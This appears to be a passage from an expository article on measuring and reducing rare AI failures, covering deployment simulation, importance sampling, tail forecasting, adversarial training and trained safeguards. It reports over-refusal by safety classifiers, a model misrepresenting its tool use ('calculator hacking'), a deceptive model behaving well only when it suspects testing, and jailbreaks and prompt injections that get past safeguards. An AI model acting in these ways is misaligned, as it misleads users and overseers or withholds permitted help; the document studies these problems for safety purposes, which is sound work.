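The team analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They predicted how often GPT-5.4 would misbehave in each of 20 ways, such as lying about tool use or producing forbidden sexual content. They registered their first predictions on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

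OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the simulation predicted rates of misbehaviour with a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several models. An error of that size would turn a true rate of 10 in 100,000 into a prediction of 15 or 6.7. When a misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, was right in 7 of the 13.

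For GPT-5.4, simply assuming that it would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was closer for only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and its average score was no better. It did better on the large changes that developers most need to be warned about, coming closer in 8 of the 11 cases where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

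The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. If the file assistant's test were off by as much, there would be 21 wrongful deletions a day instead of the predicted one.

To find the cause of such errors, the team also had GPT-5.4 redo its own real conversations. Since the model and the conversations were the same, any difference in the rates had to come from the simulated surroundings. These accounted for most of the largest errors. If the simulation had reproduced the real surroundings perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues have since fixed one likely cause, a difference between the software that ran the simulation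 and the software that serves real users.

Calculator hacking was also the method's best success at finding a new behaviour. It first appeared in GPT-5.1, and an automated search of that model's simulated replies would have revealed it before release. But the team ran this search after release, and finding one fairly common behaviour is little evidence that the search would find others.

The simulation also reduces the risk that a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of simulated ones and 5.4% of real ones as tests. The figure for traditional tests was 99% to 100%, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

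Simulating an assistant that acts on files is harder, because an unreleased model with access to real files could do the damage the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, OpenAI therefore had a second model simulate the computer's response to each command. A third model then tried to tell real sessions from simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6% of the time. After OpenAI gave the second model a copy of the code, the original session and records of past commands, the third model made this mistake 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing.

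None of this helps with very rare failures. OpenAI says that in its experiments the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If each of the file assistant's million daily tasks counts as one message, that limit is five violations a day, or about 1,800 a year. New kinds of misbehaviour must be even more common to be detected. When Williams and colleagues checked real GPT-5.4 conversations, they assumed that their search would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. Allowing for chance, they could rule out only new kinds that occur more than about once in 35,000 conversations, which would be 29 a day for the assistant. Estimating lower rates requires ways to extrapolate from the failures a test does find.

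### Testing a training method

All these tests evaluate a single trained model. A company that retrains its assistant every month, or separately for each customer, also needs to know how often its training method produces a bad model, because two training runs on the same data can differ by chance alone.

Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, looked at the published descriptions of 300 language models that developers had adapted to particular tasks. Only three descriptions included results from more than one training run, and none included a failure rate for training. Choi and colleagues propose adding a "recipe card" listing the score a trained model must reach, how many runs the developers made, how many fell short, and an upper limit on the share of runs that fail.

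The number of runs follows from the same reasoning as the rule of three, with training runs in place of tasks. To show that at most a share ε of runs fail, with a chance of at most δ of wrongly approving the method, developers need

N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε)

runs without a failure. That makes 22 runs when both values are 10%, 59 when both are 5%, and 459 when both are 1%.

Choi and colleagues tried this on 36 methods for training models to detect false answers, running each method 59 times. One method averaged a score of 0.88, above the required 0.70, but 12 of its 59 models fell short, and several did little better than guessing. Of the 27 methods whose average was high enough, 15 failed in more than 10% of runs. Another method failed in only 3 of 59 runs, or 5%, but the upper limit on its failure rate was 11%, so the runs could not show that the rate was 10% or less.

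A good result doesn't necessarily carry over to new data either. One method never failed in 59 runs on question-and-answer data, but it failed in 20 of 29 runs on dialogues. A company that trains an assistant on each customer's files would therefore have to repeat the test for each customer.

Fifty-nine training runs took between 7 minutes and 2.6 hours for the models in this study. Few companies could afford to train one of today's largest models even 22 times. They can still test the one model they release, because every copy of it is the same, but those tests give little statistical evidence about the next model. Suppose a training run for the file assistant counts as successful only if the resulting model completes 3 million tasks without a violation. Fifty-nine successful runs would take 177 million tasks and would still not rule out a failure rate of one run in 20.

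### Clean results that mislead

A test with enough tasks can still give the wrong answer, often because its inputs don't represent real use. Suppose the developers leave out tasks involving shared folders, which make up 1% of use, and the assistant wrongly deletes a folder in one of every 1,000 such tasks. At a million tasks a day, users will see ten violations a day, however many tasks the assistant passes in the test. Williams and colleagues had to exclude conversations with attached files from their main study for technical reasons, though those conversations would matter most for a file assistant. They also warn that people may use a more capable model differently, so old conversations may not represent its future use.

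The judge can also be wrong. No person can read 3 million results, so developers usually use a model or a program as the judge. If it misses half of the violations at random, a clean test supports an upper limit on the failure rate of only 6/N instead of 3/N. If it always misses a certain kind of violation, such as deletions inside compressed archives, testing more tasks won't reveal them. Developers can check the judge by planting violations. If the judge catches 59 out of 59, they can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of violations like those, though not of kinds they didn't think to plant. A judge that also wrongly flags one task in 10,000 produces 300 false alarms in 3 million tasks, and people have to find the few real violations among them.

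Finally, developers may keep testing until they like the result. Suppose the assistant's failure rate is exactly one in a million, so it should pass the 3-million-task test only 5% of the time. If the developers make a trivial change after each failed test and retest, the chance that it passes at least once in 14 attempts is 51%. If they instead run the test once, but decide after seeing one violation to extend it to 4.7 million tasks, the chance of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%.

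Choi and colleagues therefore want developers to fix the number of runs in advance, report every run including the discarded ones, and divide the permitted chance of error among all the checks they plan to make. If developers plan two checks and allow a 2.5% chance of error in each, the file assistant would need 3.7 million clean tasks to pass the first, instead of 3 million.

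## Estimating failures too rare to appear in a test

A test of 3 million tasks with no failures gives developers only an upper limit on the failure rate. The assistant may fail once in 2 million tasks or once in 2 trillion, and telling these apart by counting failures would take far more testing. Developers can get a better estimate by measuring how close each task came to going wrong, sampling from a deliberately riskier copy of the model, or calculating the risk from the network's internal workings.

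### Extrapolating from near misses

Two requests can both get a safe answer when tried once and still carry very different risks. If developers send each 1,000 times, one may lead to a wrongful deletion in ten runs and the other in none. The first request's elicitation probability, meaning its chance of causing the failure on any given run, is about 1%, so a single run would miss the failure about 99% of the time. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these probabilities to forecast how risky the worst request will be when a model receives many more requests than its developers tested.

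They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, using natural logarithms:

score = −log(−log p)

A probability of one in a million has a score of −2.6, 1% has −1.5, 50% has 0.4 and 90% has 2.3. Because the score has no upper limit, a forecast can extend a straight line indefinitely without predicting a probability above 100%.

Let S be the share of requests that score above some level s. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other maxima, shows that for many distributions the logarithm of this share is roughly a straight line at the high end:

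log S ≈ a × s + b

The slope a is negative because fewer requests reach higher scores. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. The worst of n requests should score about as high as the level that one request in n exceeds. Call that level Q(n). There S equals 1/n, so

−log n = a × Q(n) + b

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

Jones and colleagues write log n − b in the last line, which appears to be a mistake because it doesn't follow from the line above. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) gives the formula with a plus sign.

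Suppose developers test the file assistant on requests that are easy to misread. One request in 100 scores above −1.5, which corresponds to a p of about 1%, and the slope is −2. Putting n = 100 into the formula gives b ≈ −7.6. For 10,000 requests, the forecast is

Q(10,000) = −(9.2 − 7.6)/(−2) ≈ 0.8

which corresponds to a probability of about 64%. A test in which the riskiest request fails about once in 90 runs therefore points to another request, somewhere among 10,000, that fails in most runs. By the same line, about one such request in 4,200 has more than an even chance of causing a violation.

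The forecast depends heavily on the slope, and ten scores are not many for estimating it. A slope of −3 would give the worst of 10,000 requests a probability of 38%, and a slope of −1.5 would give it 81%.

### How good the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, from 100 to 1,000 requests, 72% of the forecasts were that close.

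A forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because it gives developers false reassurance. The straight-line method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten.

Small risks also add up over many requests, so Jones and colleagues forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer across all of them. Their forecasts from 1,000 test requests were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the bell-curve method. Being off by a factor of 20 could mean predicting one violation every 20 days for an assistant that commits one a day.

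In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues used a shortcut and calculated the probability of one particular harmful text. This takes a single pass through the model, but the same instructions can be written in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, they sampled 100 to 500 full answers per request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. Their forecasts in that experiment were off by 17 percentage points on average, and the researchers correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time in 75% of cases.

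The researchers expect the method to extend to billions of requests, since that means extending the line only slightly on a logarithmic chart. But their experiments never went beyond a thousandfold increase, and the line may bend after that.

### Kinds of input that the test lacks

The forecast also assumes that the test contains the kinds of request that cause the worst failures. Suppose one task in 10,000 involves a folder name that begins with a space, and the assistant nearly always deletes the wrong folder in those tasks. A test of 1,000 tasks has a 90% chance of containing none of them. If it contains none, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary tasks, and the line through them predicts only how bad the worst ordinary task will be. Yet among a million tasks, about 100 will involve such a name. Fitting a different curve would not help, because scores on ordinary tasks don't show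 how the assistant handles these names.

Schwarzer and Niekum also found underestimates in practice. They took real user prompts labeled "toxic" and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Jones and colleagues that most forecasts were too high. Schwarzer and Niekum explain the difference by splitting the forecast error into parts. One part is noise, which usually raises the forecast because the standard way of plotting the highest scores treats them as slightly more common than they typically are. A second part depends on whether the true curve bends away from the line, and can raise or lower the forecast. A missing kind of input always lowers the forecast, and this effect can outweigh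 the others.

A small shift in the input distribution can also make these estimates wrong. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two input distributions can be nearly identical by standard measures yet have worst cases that differ by any amount, if the model receives enough requests.

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model so that the simple forecast works. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of tasks at random into a small test and a larger group that represents real use. They use the small test to forecast the worst case in the larger group, then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error. Without a safeguard, these adjustments can improve the forecast by making the model worse. In one trial, the highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from about 11% to over 50% while the forecast improved. To prevent this, they usually block the part of each adjustment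 that would raise a task's risk.

In that password game, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a group of 891 usually contained at least one. The training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, while training that simply lowered the risk cut it by a factor of less than 6, although it made leaks about as rare. In a second experiment, where a program had to cross a grid without stepping into traps, the two kinds of training improved the forecast by similar factors, 14 and 15.

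The training works on rare attacks or layouts because its task sets contain them. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method only on new tasks of the kinds used in training. If the assistant's developers have never thought of folder names with spaces and none appear in their training tasks, there is no reason to expect the method to make the deletions those names cause predictable.

### Sampling from a riskier copy

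Importance sampling makes rare failures common in a test, then corrects the estimate of their probability to account for the change. Suppose that on a certain request the assistant wrongly deletes a folder in one run out of 10,000, using either command A (probability 0.00008) or command B (probability 0.00002). The developers haven't thought of these commands, so they don't know the total, but they can have the model calculate the probability of any command they see.

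They build a reckless copy that uses A in 30% of runs and B in 20%. Each time the copy uses A, they count it as 0.00008/0.3 of a violation, and each B as 0.00002/0.2. In 100 runs they expect 30 uses of A and 20 of B:

(30 × 0.00008/0.3 + 20 × 0.00002/0.2)/100 = (0.008 + 0.002)/100 = 0.0001

This is the original assistant's failure rate on the request, from 100 runs instead of many tens of thousands.

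The general formula follows in one step. Let p(x) be the original model's probability of producing answer x, let q(x) be the copy's, and let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

failure rate = Σ p(x) × h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the copy's answers, so developers can estimate it by sampling from the copy and averaging p(x)/q(x) × h(x).

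This method works only if the copy fails in all the ways the original does. Suppose the reckless copy uses B in one run in 1,000. In 90% of 100-run experiments, B never appears, and the estimate is typically 0.00008, a fifth too low. In most of the other experiments, B appears once, with a weight of 0.02, and the estimate jumps to about 0.00028. The average over many experiments is still right, but developers who run one experiment will probably get a number that is too low and see nothing wrong with it.

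### Asking 10,000 times

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first measured how many failures a test misses when it tries each request only once. They gave five models 313 harmful requests from a standard benchmark, without any tricks to get around the models' safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most probable next word, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random word choice, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

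Another model judged these answers, and its false alarms could inflate the figures. If it wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless answers, 63% of completely safe requests would appear to have produced harm. Olmo's figure suggests that the judge raised fewer false alarms than that. Even if every flag on Olmo's answers were a mistake, the same false-alarm rate would explain only about 18 of Llama's 74 percentage points.

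Angell and colleagues then estimated the probabilities by importance sampling. They made the riskier copies by steering, which means shifting a model's internal activity in a direction associated with the unwanted behaviour. They kept each copy close enough to the original to avoid extreme weights. They matched the estimates from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. With 500 samples, they could estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. At that probability, 500 direct samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer.

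Because each estimate took little computation, they could check how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model write 25 versions of each of 309 requests, keeping roughly the same meaning and not trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 was five in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 for the riskiest of the 25 versions. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore little help in predicting what happens when thousands of users phrase the same request in their own way.

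To cover a range of wordings, Angell and colleagues combined the two methods. They estimated the risk of 30% of the reworded requests by importance sampling, then used extreme value theory to predict the highest risk among the remaining 70%, with good results. The test was fairly easy because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first and, since the split was random, most requests probably had versions in both groups.

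Importance sampling also gets harder as tasks get longer, because the weight of a whole task is the product of the weights of its steps. If the copy is twice as likely as the original to take each of 50 steps, that task's weight is about 10⁻¹⁵. A few tasks with much larger weights can determine the whole estimate. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the method to longer conversations but tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason first. Schwarzer and Niekum add that provoking many severe failures on purpose may be dangerous, so the file assistant's reckless copy should run in a sandbox.

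### Reaching a rare failure in stages

A rare event often happens through a series of steps that are each less rare. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate how often a model produces an extremely long answer. Its method, RareTrap, only requires sending prompts and reading the responses.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, they began with 1,000 prompts and kept the 100 with the longest answers, all at least 492 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). They varied these prompts slightly and kept only variations whose answers were also that long, until they again had 1,000. The longest tenth of these answers reached 1,022 tokens, and the longest tenth of the next round reached 2,243. In the final round, 23.3% of answers reached the target of 6,000. Multiplying the shares gives the probability for the original prompts:

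0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.233 = 0.000233

This took 3,700 prompts. That many ordinary prompts would have produced fewer than one such answer on average. Eshra and colleagues found that the method agreed with direct sampling in four cases where they could compare the two, but they make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events.

The number applies to artificial prompts, which RareTrap assembles from the vocabulary of a second, smaller model. Using a different second model changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a way to compare models under the same conditions, not as rates users will experience. The method also needs failures that vary by degree, as length does. A folder is either deleted or not, so the file assistant's developers would have to invent a scale, for example from listing a folder's contents, through drafting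 a deletion command, to running it.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to partly written answers. Suppose a model has begun 1,000 answers to one request, each with a weight of 1/1,000, and ten look as if they may turn harmful. The method generates 500 continuations from each group. Those from the suspicious ten share a total weight of 0.01, or 0.00002 each, and those from the other 990 share the remaining 0.99. If 50 continuations from the suspicious group end in harm and none from the other group do, the estimated probability of harm is 50 × 0.00002, or one in 1,000.

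Because every word still comes from the original model, a bad grouping makes the estimate noisier but leaves it right on average. The ideal grouping would use each unfinished answer's chance of ending in harm, but *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that before the first word, that chance is the number being estimated. Liu and colleagues use patterns in the model's internal activity as a substitute early in the answer.

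On three categories of harmful request to Llama-3.1-8B, their average estimates were off by 14% to 26%, compared with 31% to 129% for the method of Angell and colleagues. These harmful answers were not very rare, occurring at rates between 0.25% and 3.8%. For a small model that wrote a toxic story about once in 80,000 tries, one of the best versions of their method was nearly right on average over 40 runs. But the typical spread between runs was larger than the estimate, so a single run could have been badly wrong.

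Developers can reuse the samples if they change their definition of harm. When Liu and colleagues widened their definition of toxicity, most versions of their method used the old samples to give estimates within about 2% of the reference value. Angell and colleagues' method was off by 58%, because its riskier copy had concentrated on outputs that met the old definition. The same would happen if the file assistant's developers decided that overwriting a file also counts as deleting it.

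### Calculating the risk from inside the network

The methods described so far all need the model to fail, or nearly fail, on an input someone has tried. In *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, the Alignment Research Center, a research group founded by Paul Christiano, proposes to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding any such input.

It may be possible to estimate the chance of a failure without finding an example of it, as the hash function SHA-256 illustrates. SHA-256 turns any input into a string of 256 ones and zeros that looks random. Nobody knows how to find an input that produces a particular string, but the chance that a random input does so is easy to estimate at one in 2²⁵⁶. The Alignment Research Center notes that reasoning about the function gives this estimate even though a search for such an input would fail.

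In the simplest version for a neural network, researchers start with a mathematical description of the inputs, such as their average and spread, and use the network's parameters to calculate the same quantities after each layer. Suppose the model fails only if some internal value exceeds 5, and the calculation gives that value an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the value follows a bell curve, the failure rate is about one in 3.5 million, even if nobody has ever seen the value exceed 4.

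The assumptions can be badly wrong. In an example from the Center, a network's first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no answer, and the second layer computes it again and checks whether the two answers match, which they always do. A layer-by-layer calculation doesn't track how the first answer was computed, so it treats the two answers as separate coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of a match. For the same reason, an assistant with two safety checks that rely on the same hidden calculation could look much safer than it is.

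The Center argues that rough estimates would still be useful against the most worrying case, a model that behaves well only because it suspects it is being tested. Such a model might mistake a test for real use only once in a trillion tests, which no search would find. A harmless model would almost never cause a complicated catastrophe by accident, so even a crude estimate could tell the two apart. This requires a detector that recognises catastrophic actions at least some of the time, and the Center says it doesn't know how to build one. If a deceptive model knew of a harmful action that the detector always misses, its estimated risk would be as low as a harmless model's.

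*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared this approach with importance sampling on small language models of one, two and four layers. Each method estimated how often a model's top choice for the next token would be a particular token, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each could use about as much computation as 65,000 runs of the model, too few for direct sampling to find most of these events even once.

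Importance sampling searched for inputs that lead to the token. The alternative recorded the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs, split each record into two parts, and combined every first part with every second part. A thousand records give a million combinations, some more extreme than any real record. Importance sampling did better, and both beat direct sampling.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, question how much that ranking means. When importance sampling finds no suitable input, it estimates a probability of exactly zero, which the scoring rule would penalize infinitely. Wu and Hilton avoided this by first adjusting each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice. Parulekar and Liu instead use a score that can handle zeros. They also introduce a staged method that works on internal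 activity, which often did best when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates equally. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the method of recombining records could do best because it tends to overestimate. That bias may be welcome to someone deciding whether to release the file assistant.

### Beating random sampling, for random networks

In 2025, the Alignment Research Center reoriented its work around one goal, outperforming random sampling at understanding what a network will do, according to its *Competing with sampling*. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) achieved this for one simple type of network in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method carries forward the averages and spreads, along with further quantities, called cumulants, that describe how far the values depart from a bell curve. In a network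 with layers n units wide, it needs about 1/n of the time sampling needs for the same accuracy, provided the network is wide enough and the required accuracy is high.

The method did especially well on rare events. With the computation needed for 5,695 samples, its typical error stayed below 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. For events that rare, direct sampling with the same computation does worse than guessing zero, because the typical error of N samples is larger than the probability itself once an event is rarer than one in N.

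These networks were untrained, with random parameters. Wu and colleagues have guarantees only for such networks, and in experiments with eight hidden layers their most detailed calculations did worse than sampling. Training gives a network structure that the method doesn't yet account for, and the file assistant's behaviour comes entirely from that structure. Wu and colleagues suggest that the history of the training run could help identify this structure, but they leave that to future work.

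If methods for estimating rare failures succeed, developers could also use the estimates to train safer models. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to train a model until its estimated rate of catastrophes is acceptably small. Unlike adversarial training, this could make a failure less likely before anyone has found an input that causes it.

### Which methods a developer can use

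The methods differ in what developers must have before they can start:

| Method | Access to the model | Definition of failure | Inputs | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation from near misses | Word probabilities or many repeated runs | A judge or a fixed harmful text | A test that represents real use | Too low if a kind of input is missing |
| Importance sampling with a steered copy | Parameters | A judge for each answer | A fixed list of requests | Too low if the copy misses a way of failing |
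| RareTrap | Prompts and responses only | A scale of severity | Artificial prompts | Rates that don't apply to real users |
| Weighted ensembles | Internal activity | A score for each answer | One request at a time | Large differences between runs |
| Calculation from internals | Parameters | A mathematical formula or a second network | A mathematical description | Wrong in either direction if hidden links go unnoticed |

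The deletion rule is easier to check than most because a program can compare each deletion with the recorded permissions, whereas a judge of "harmful" answers has to interpret text. The developers also have a log of real tasks. If they have the model's parameters, they could use importance sampling to estimate the risk of several thousand logged requests, then extrapolate from the highest estimates. If they rent the model from another company and see only its responses, they can run each request repeatedly, but running 1,000 requests 1,000 times each takes a million runs, and they would still learn little about elicitation probabilities below one in 1,000.

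Before relying on a forecast for a billion tasks, testers can check the forecasting method on a number of tasks small enough to run and count the violations. For example, they could use results from 1,000 tasks to predict how many violations a test of 3 million will show, then run the 3 million. A large error would be a good reason to distrust the forecast for a billion. An accurate prediction would be weaker evidence in the forecast's favor, since a kind of task that arises once in 100 million would probably be absent from both tests.

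## Searching for failures and training them out

If the estimated failure rate is too high, developers can search for inputs that cause violations and train the assistant on them, a method called adversarial training. Training can then include a situation that would come up only once in a billion ordinary tasks, provided somebody finds it.

### A loop that ends without catastrophes

Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* describes how such training could work in principle. The system goes through a series of episodes, each of which would be a single task for the file assistant. In each episode, the system earns a reward between 0 and 1 and produces a transcript of everything it observed and did. During training, a judge can label any transcript as catastrophic or not, even one that researchers made up. In real use there is no time to ask the judge, and the first catastrophe counts as complete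 failure.

Developers could simply use a judge to block bad actions if it were quick and cheap enough to check every action, as a program is for the deletion rule. Judging whether a new filing system will ruin a company takes much longer.

Christiano also assumes that at least one policy never causes a catastrophe, whatever its surroundings do. Developers could then harden a learner by repeating these steps before every real episode:

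1. Run the learner in every possible environment and collect the transcripts.
2. If any transcript is catastrophic, add it to the training data with a reward of −1 and go back to step 1.
3. If none is, begin the real episode.

The loop ends because a competent learner makes only a limited number of mistakes. For example, the halving algorithm makes at most ten mistakes when it starts with 1,024 candidate rules, so the search could find at most ten catastrophes before only the true rule was left. For learners in general, Christiano gives an upper limit equal to the time needed to learn the best catastrophe-free policy plus the number of real episodes. All these catastrophes happen in simulation. Once the search finds no more of them, and if the judge makes no mistakes, the developers could guarantee that no input leads to a violation.

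Step 1 makes the loop impractical. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word requests. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 3 × 10²³ years, and an eleventh word would multiply that by 10,000.

Christiano therefore replaces the exhaustive search with an adversary, a second learner that plays the part of the environment and tries to provoke a catastrophe. The adversary gets a reward of +1 when it wins a game and −1 when it loses. After each adversary win, the original learner trains on the transcript with a reward of −1. The real episode begins once the adversary has lost a set number of games in a row.

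This version is practical to run, but it no longer provides a guarantee. If the adversary loses 3,000 games in a row, the rule of three suggests that it wins fewer than one game in 1,000. That estimate applies only to this adversary, and users may do things it never tries. Christiano says the approach has serious problems and doesn't expect it to work on its own.

### Judging decisions instead of outcomes

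Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, questioned the assumption that some policy is always safe. If the disk fails at noon whatever the assistant does, the folder is lost under every policy. A judge that looks only at outcomes and counts every lost folder as a catastrophe would therefore find one under every policy.

Another reader replied that Christiano's judge sees actions as well as observations, and should label a transcript catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision in a situation people could reasonably expect it to handle. The reader added that a system required to prevent every catastrophe would spend much of its effort guarding against disasters instead of doing its work. Shah answered that training with such a judge prevents only foreseeable catastrophes, not all of them, and that *Learning with catastrophes* should have said that the judge must label transcripts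 this way. The other reader agreed.

Judging the file assistant by its decisions has little downside, since its rule concerns what it does and not whether folders are lost. But it makes the judge's work harder. If a user writes "get rid of the old stuff" and the assistant deletes a folder the user wanted, the judge has to decide whether the assistant made a bad decision or interpreted the request reasonably.

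Another comment suggested training a separate network to predict the judge's verdicts, so that the system could use its predictions when there was no time to ask the judge. A few years later, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested a similar setup in an experiment that Christiano had proposed.

### Redwood's story writer

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a language model read three sentences of fan fiction and write the next one. They counted a sentence as a catastrophe if it introduced or worsened a physical injury. The rule was arbitrary, but it was useful because people can recognise an injury fairly easily but can't define one exactly for a computer.

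A second model, the classifier, estimated how likely each proposed sentence was to contain an injury. The researchers set it to reject any sentence to which it gave more than about a 0.2% chance. The system kept proposing sentences until the classifier accepted one, and gave up after 100 attempts.

At that threshold it also rejected about a quarter of harmless sentences. This hardly hurt the stories. People comparing filtered with unfiltered sentences preferred the filtered ones about 49% of the time, and 50% would mean no loss of quality. A story can continue in many ways, so the system can easily propose another sentence. But a user who wants a particular folder deleted can't accept a substitute, so a file assistant that refused a quarter of legitimate deletions would be close to useless.

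The team collected attacks in three rounds:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 examples by hand, trying to describe an injury that the classifier would score below 5%.
- The language model GPT-3 reworded such examples, which produced another 12,514.
- Contractors rewrote existing sentences with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, which produced 4,904 more.

People then labelled all the examples, since many turned out not to describe an injury. The researchers trained a new classifier after each round. They replaced an ordinary example in the training set with each new one, so that a larger training set could not explain any improvement.

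Without a filter, 2.4% of the sentences in a random test contained an injury. A classifier with ordinary training and a strict threshold reduced this to an estimated 0.003%, making injuries about 800 times rarer. After all three rounds of adversarial training, the estimate was 0.002%. Each estimate rests on just two missed injuries out of 2,447, too few to show a real difference. Distinguishing rates that close would take roughly 6 million labelled sentences per classifier, and the test had 100,033. Even a failure rate of 0.002% would mean 20 wrongful deletions a day for the file assistant.

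Adversarial training made attacks slower. Ziegler and colleagues report in the published version that contractors with the tool needed 13 minutes on average to fool the original classifier and 26 minutes to fool the final one. Without the tool, the time rose from 20 to 44 minutes. Examples that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones, which suggests that its remaining weaknesses had been there from the start.

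In AXRP's *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, a podcast interview, Ziegler called the results "a little bit disappointing" compared with the team's original hopes. Redwood later said that its first announcement had been too positive and misleading about how much the project had achieved. After publication, a team member had written an explicit description of a violent death that the final classifier accepted, in only about 40 minutes. Redwood didn't take this as proof that adversarial training fails, because its own choices in training may have been poor.

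### Trained safeguards in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its researchers train them on synthetic examples and pay outsiders to attack them. The target is a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compare several designs:

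| Design | Attack queries | Serious weaknesses found | Per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 9 |
| A cheap classifier that passes suspicious cases to a better one | 569,000 | 5 | 9 |

The numbers are so small that attackers would find two weaknesses or fewer about one time in five even if the second design were no better than the first. The third result is stronger evidence, since it would have about a 5% chance of occurring without any improvement, but the researchers had changed the questions and the payments by then.

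The final system adds a check on the model's internal activity. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that got detailed answers to all eight target questions. When Anthropic ran the system on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for the previous generation. At a million requests a day, that would be 500 refusals instead of 3,800.

Such an average can hide frequent mistakes for a few users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the previous generation, reports that the classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general exam but 26% of those in a much harder science test. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes. A file assistant could similarly refuse one deletion in 20 if deletions make up 1% of its tasks and account for all 500 daily refusals.

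Developers have to report wrongful refusals, because a safeguard that refuses everything resists every attack. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a screen for AI-designed genetic sequences, makes this point and reports that the screen refused none of 288 legitimate research requests. By the rule of three, the true rate of wrongful refusals could still be as high as about 1%.

Ziegler and colleagues had tried to train a language model as their attacker and failed. OpenAI now routinely uses automated attackers, including for prompt injection, in which a web page or file contains instructions meant to take over the assistant that reads it. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, so about 18 times fewer succeeded. The two models also differ in other ways, so adversarial training may not explain the whole improvement.

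The remaining 0.21% matters when attackers can keep trying. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. In another test, OpenAI therefore passes a model only if it withstands every attempt an attacker is allowed.

OpenAI says Astra also refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models. Stronger safeguards don't always bring that improvement. The safeguards OpenAI introduced for GPT-5.6 Sol blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as before, but OpenAI acknowledged that they also got in the way of legitimate users. Those users can retry their requests on a less capable model.

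### Reading a search that finds nothing

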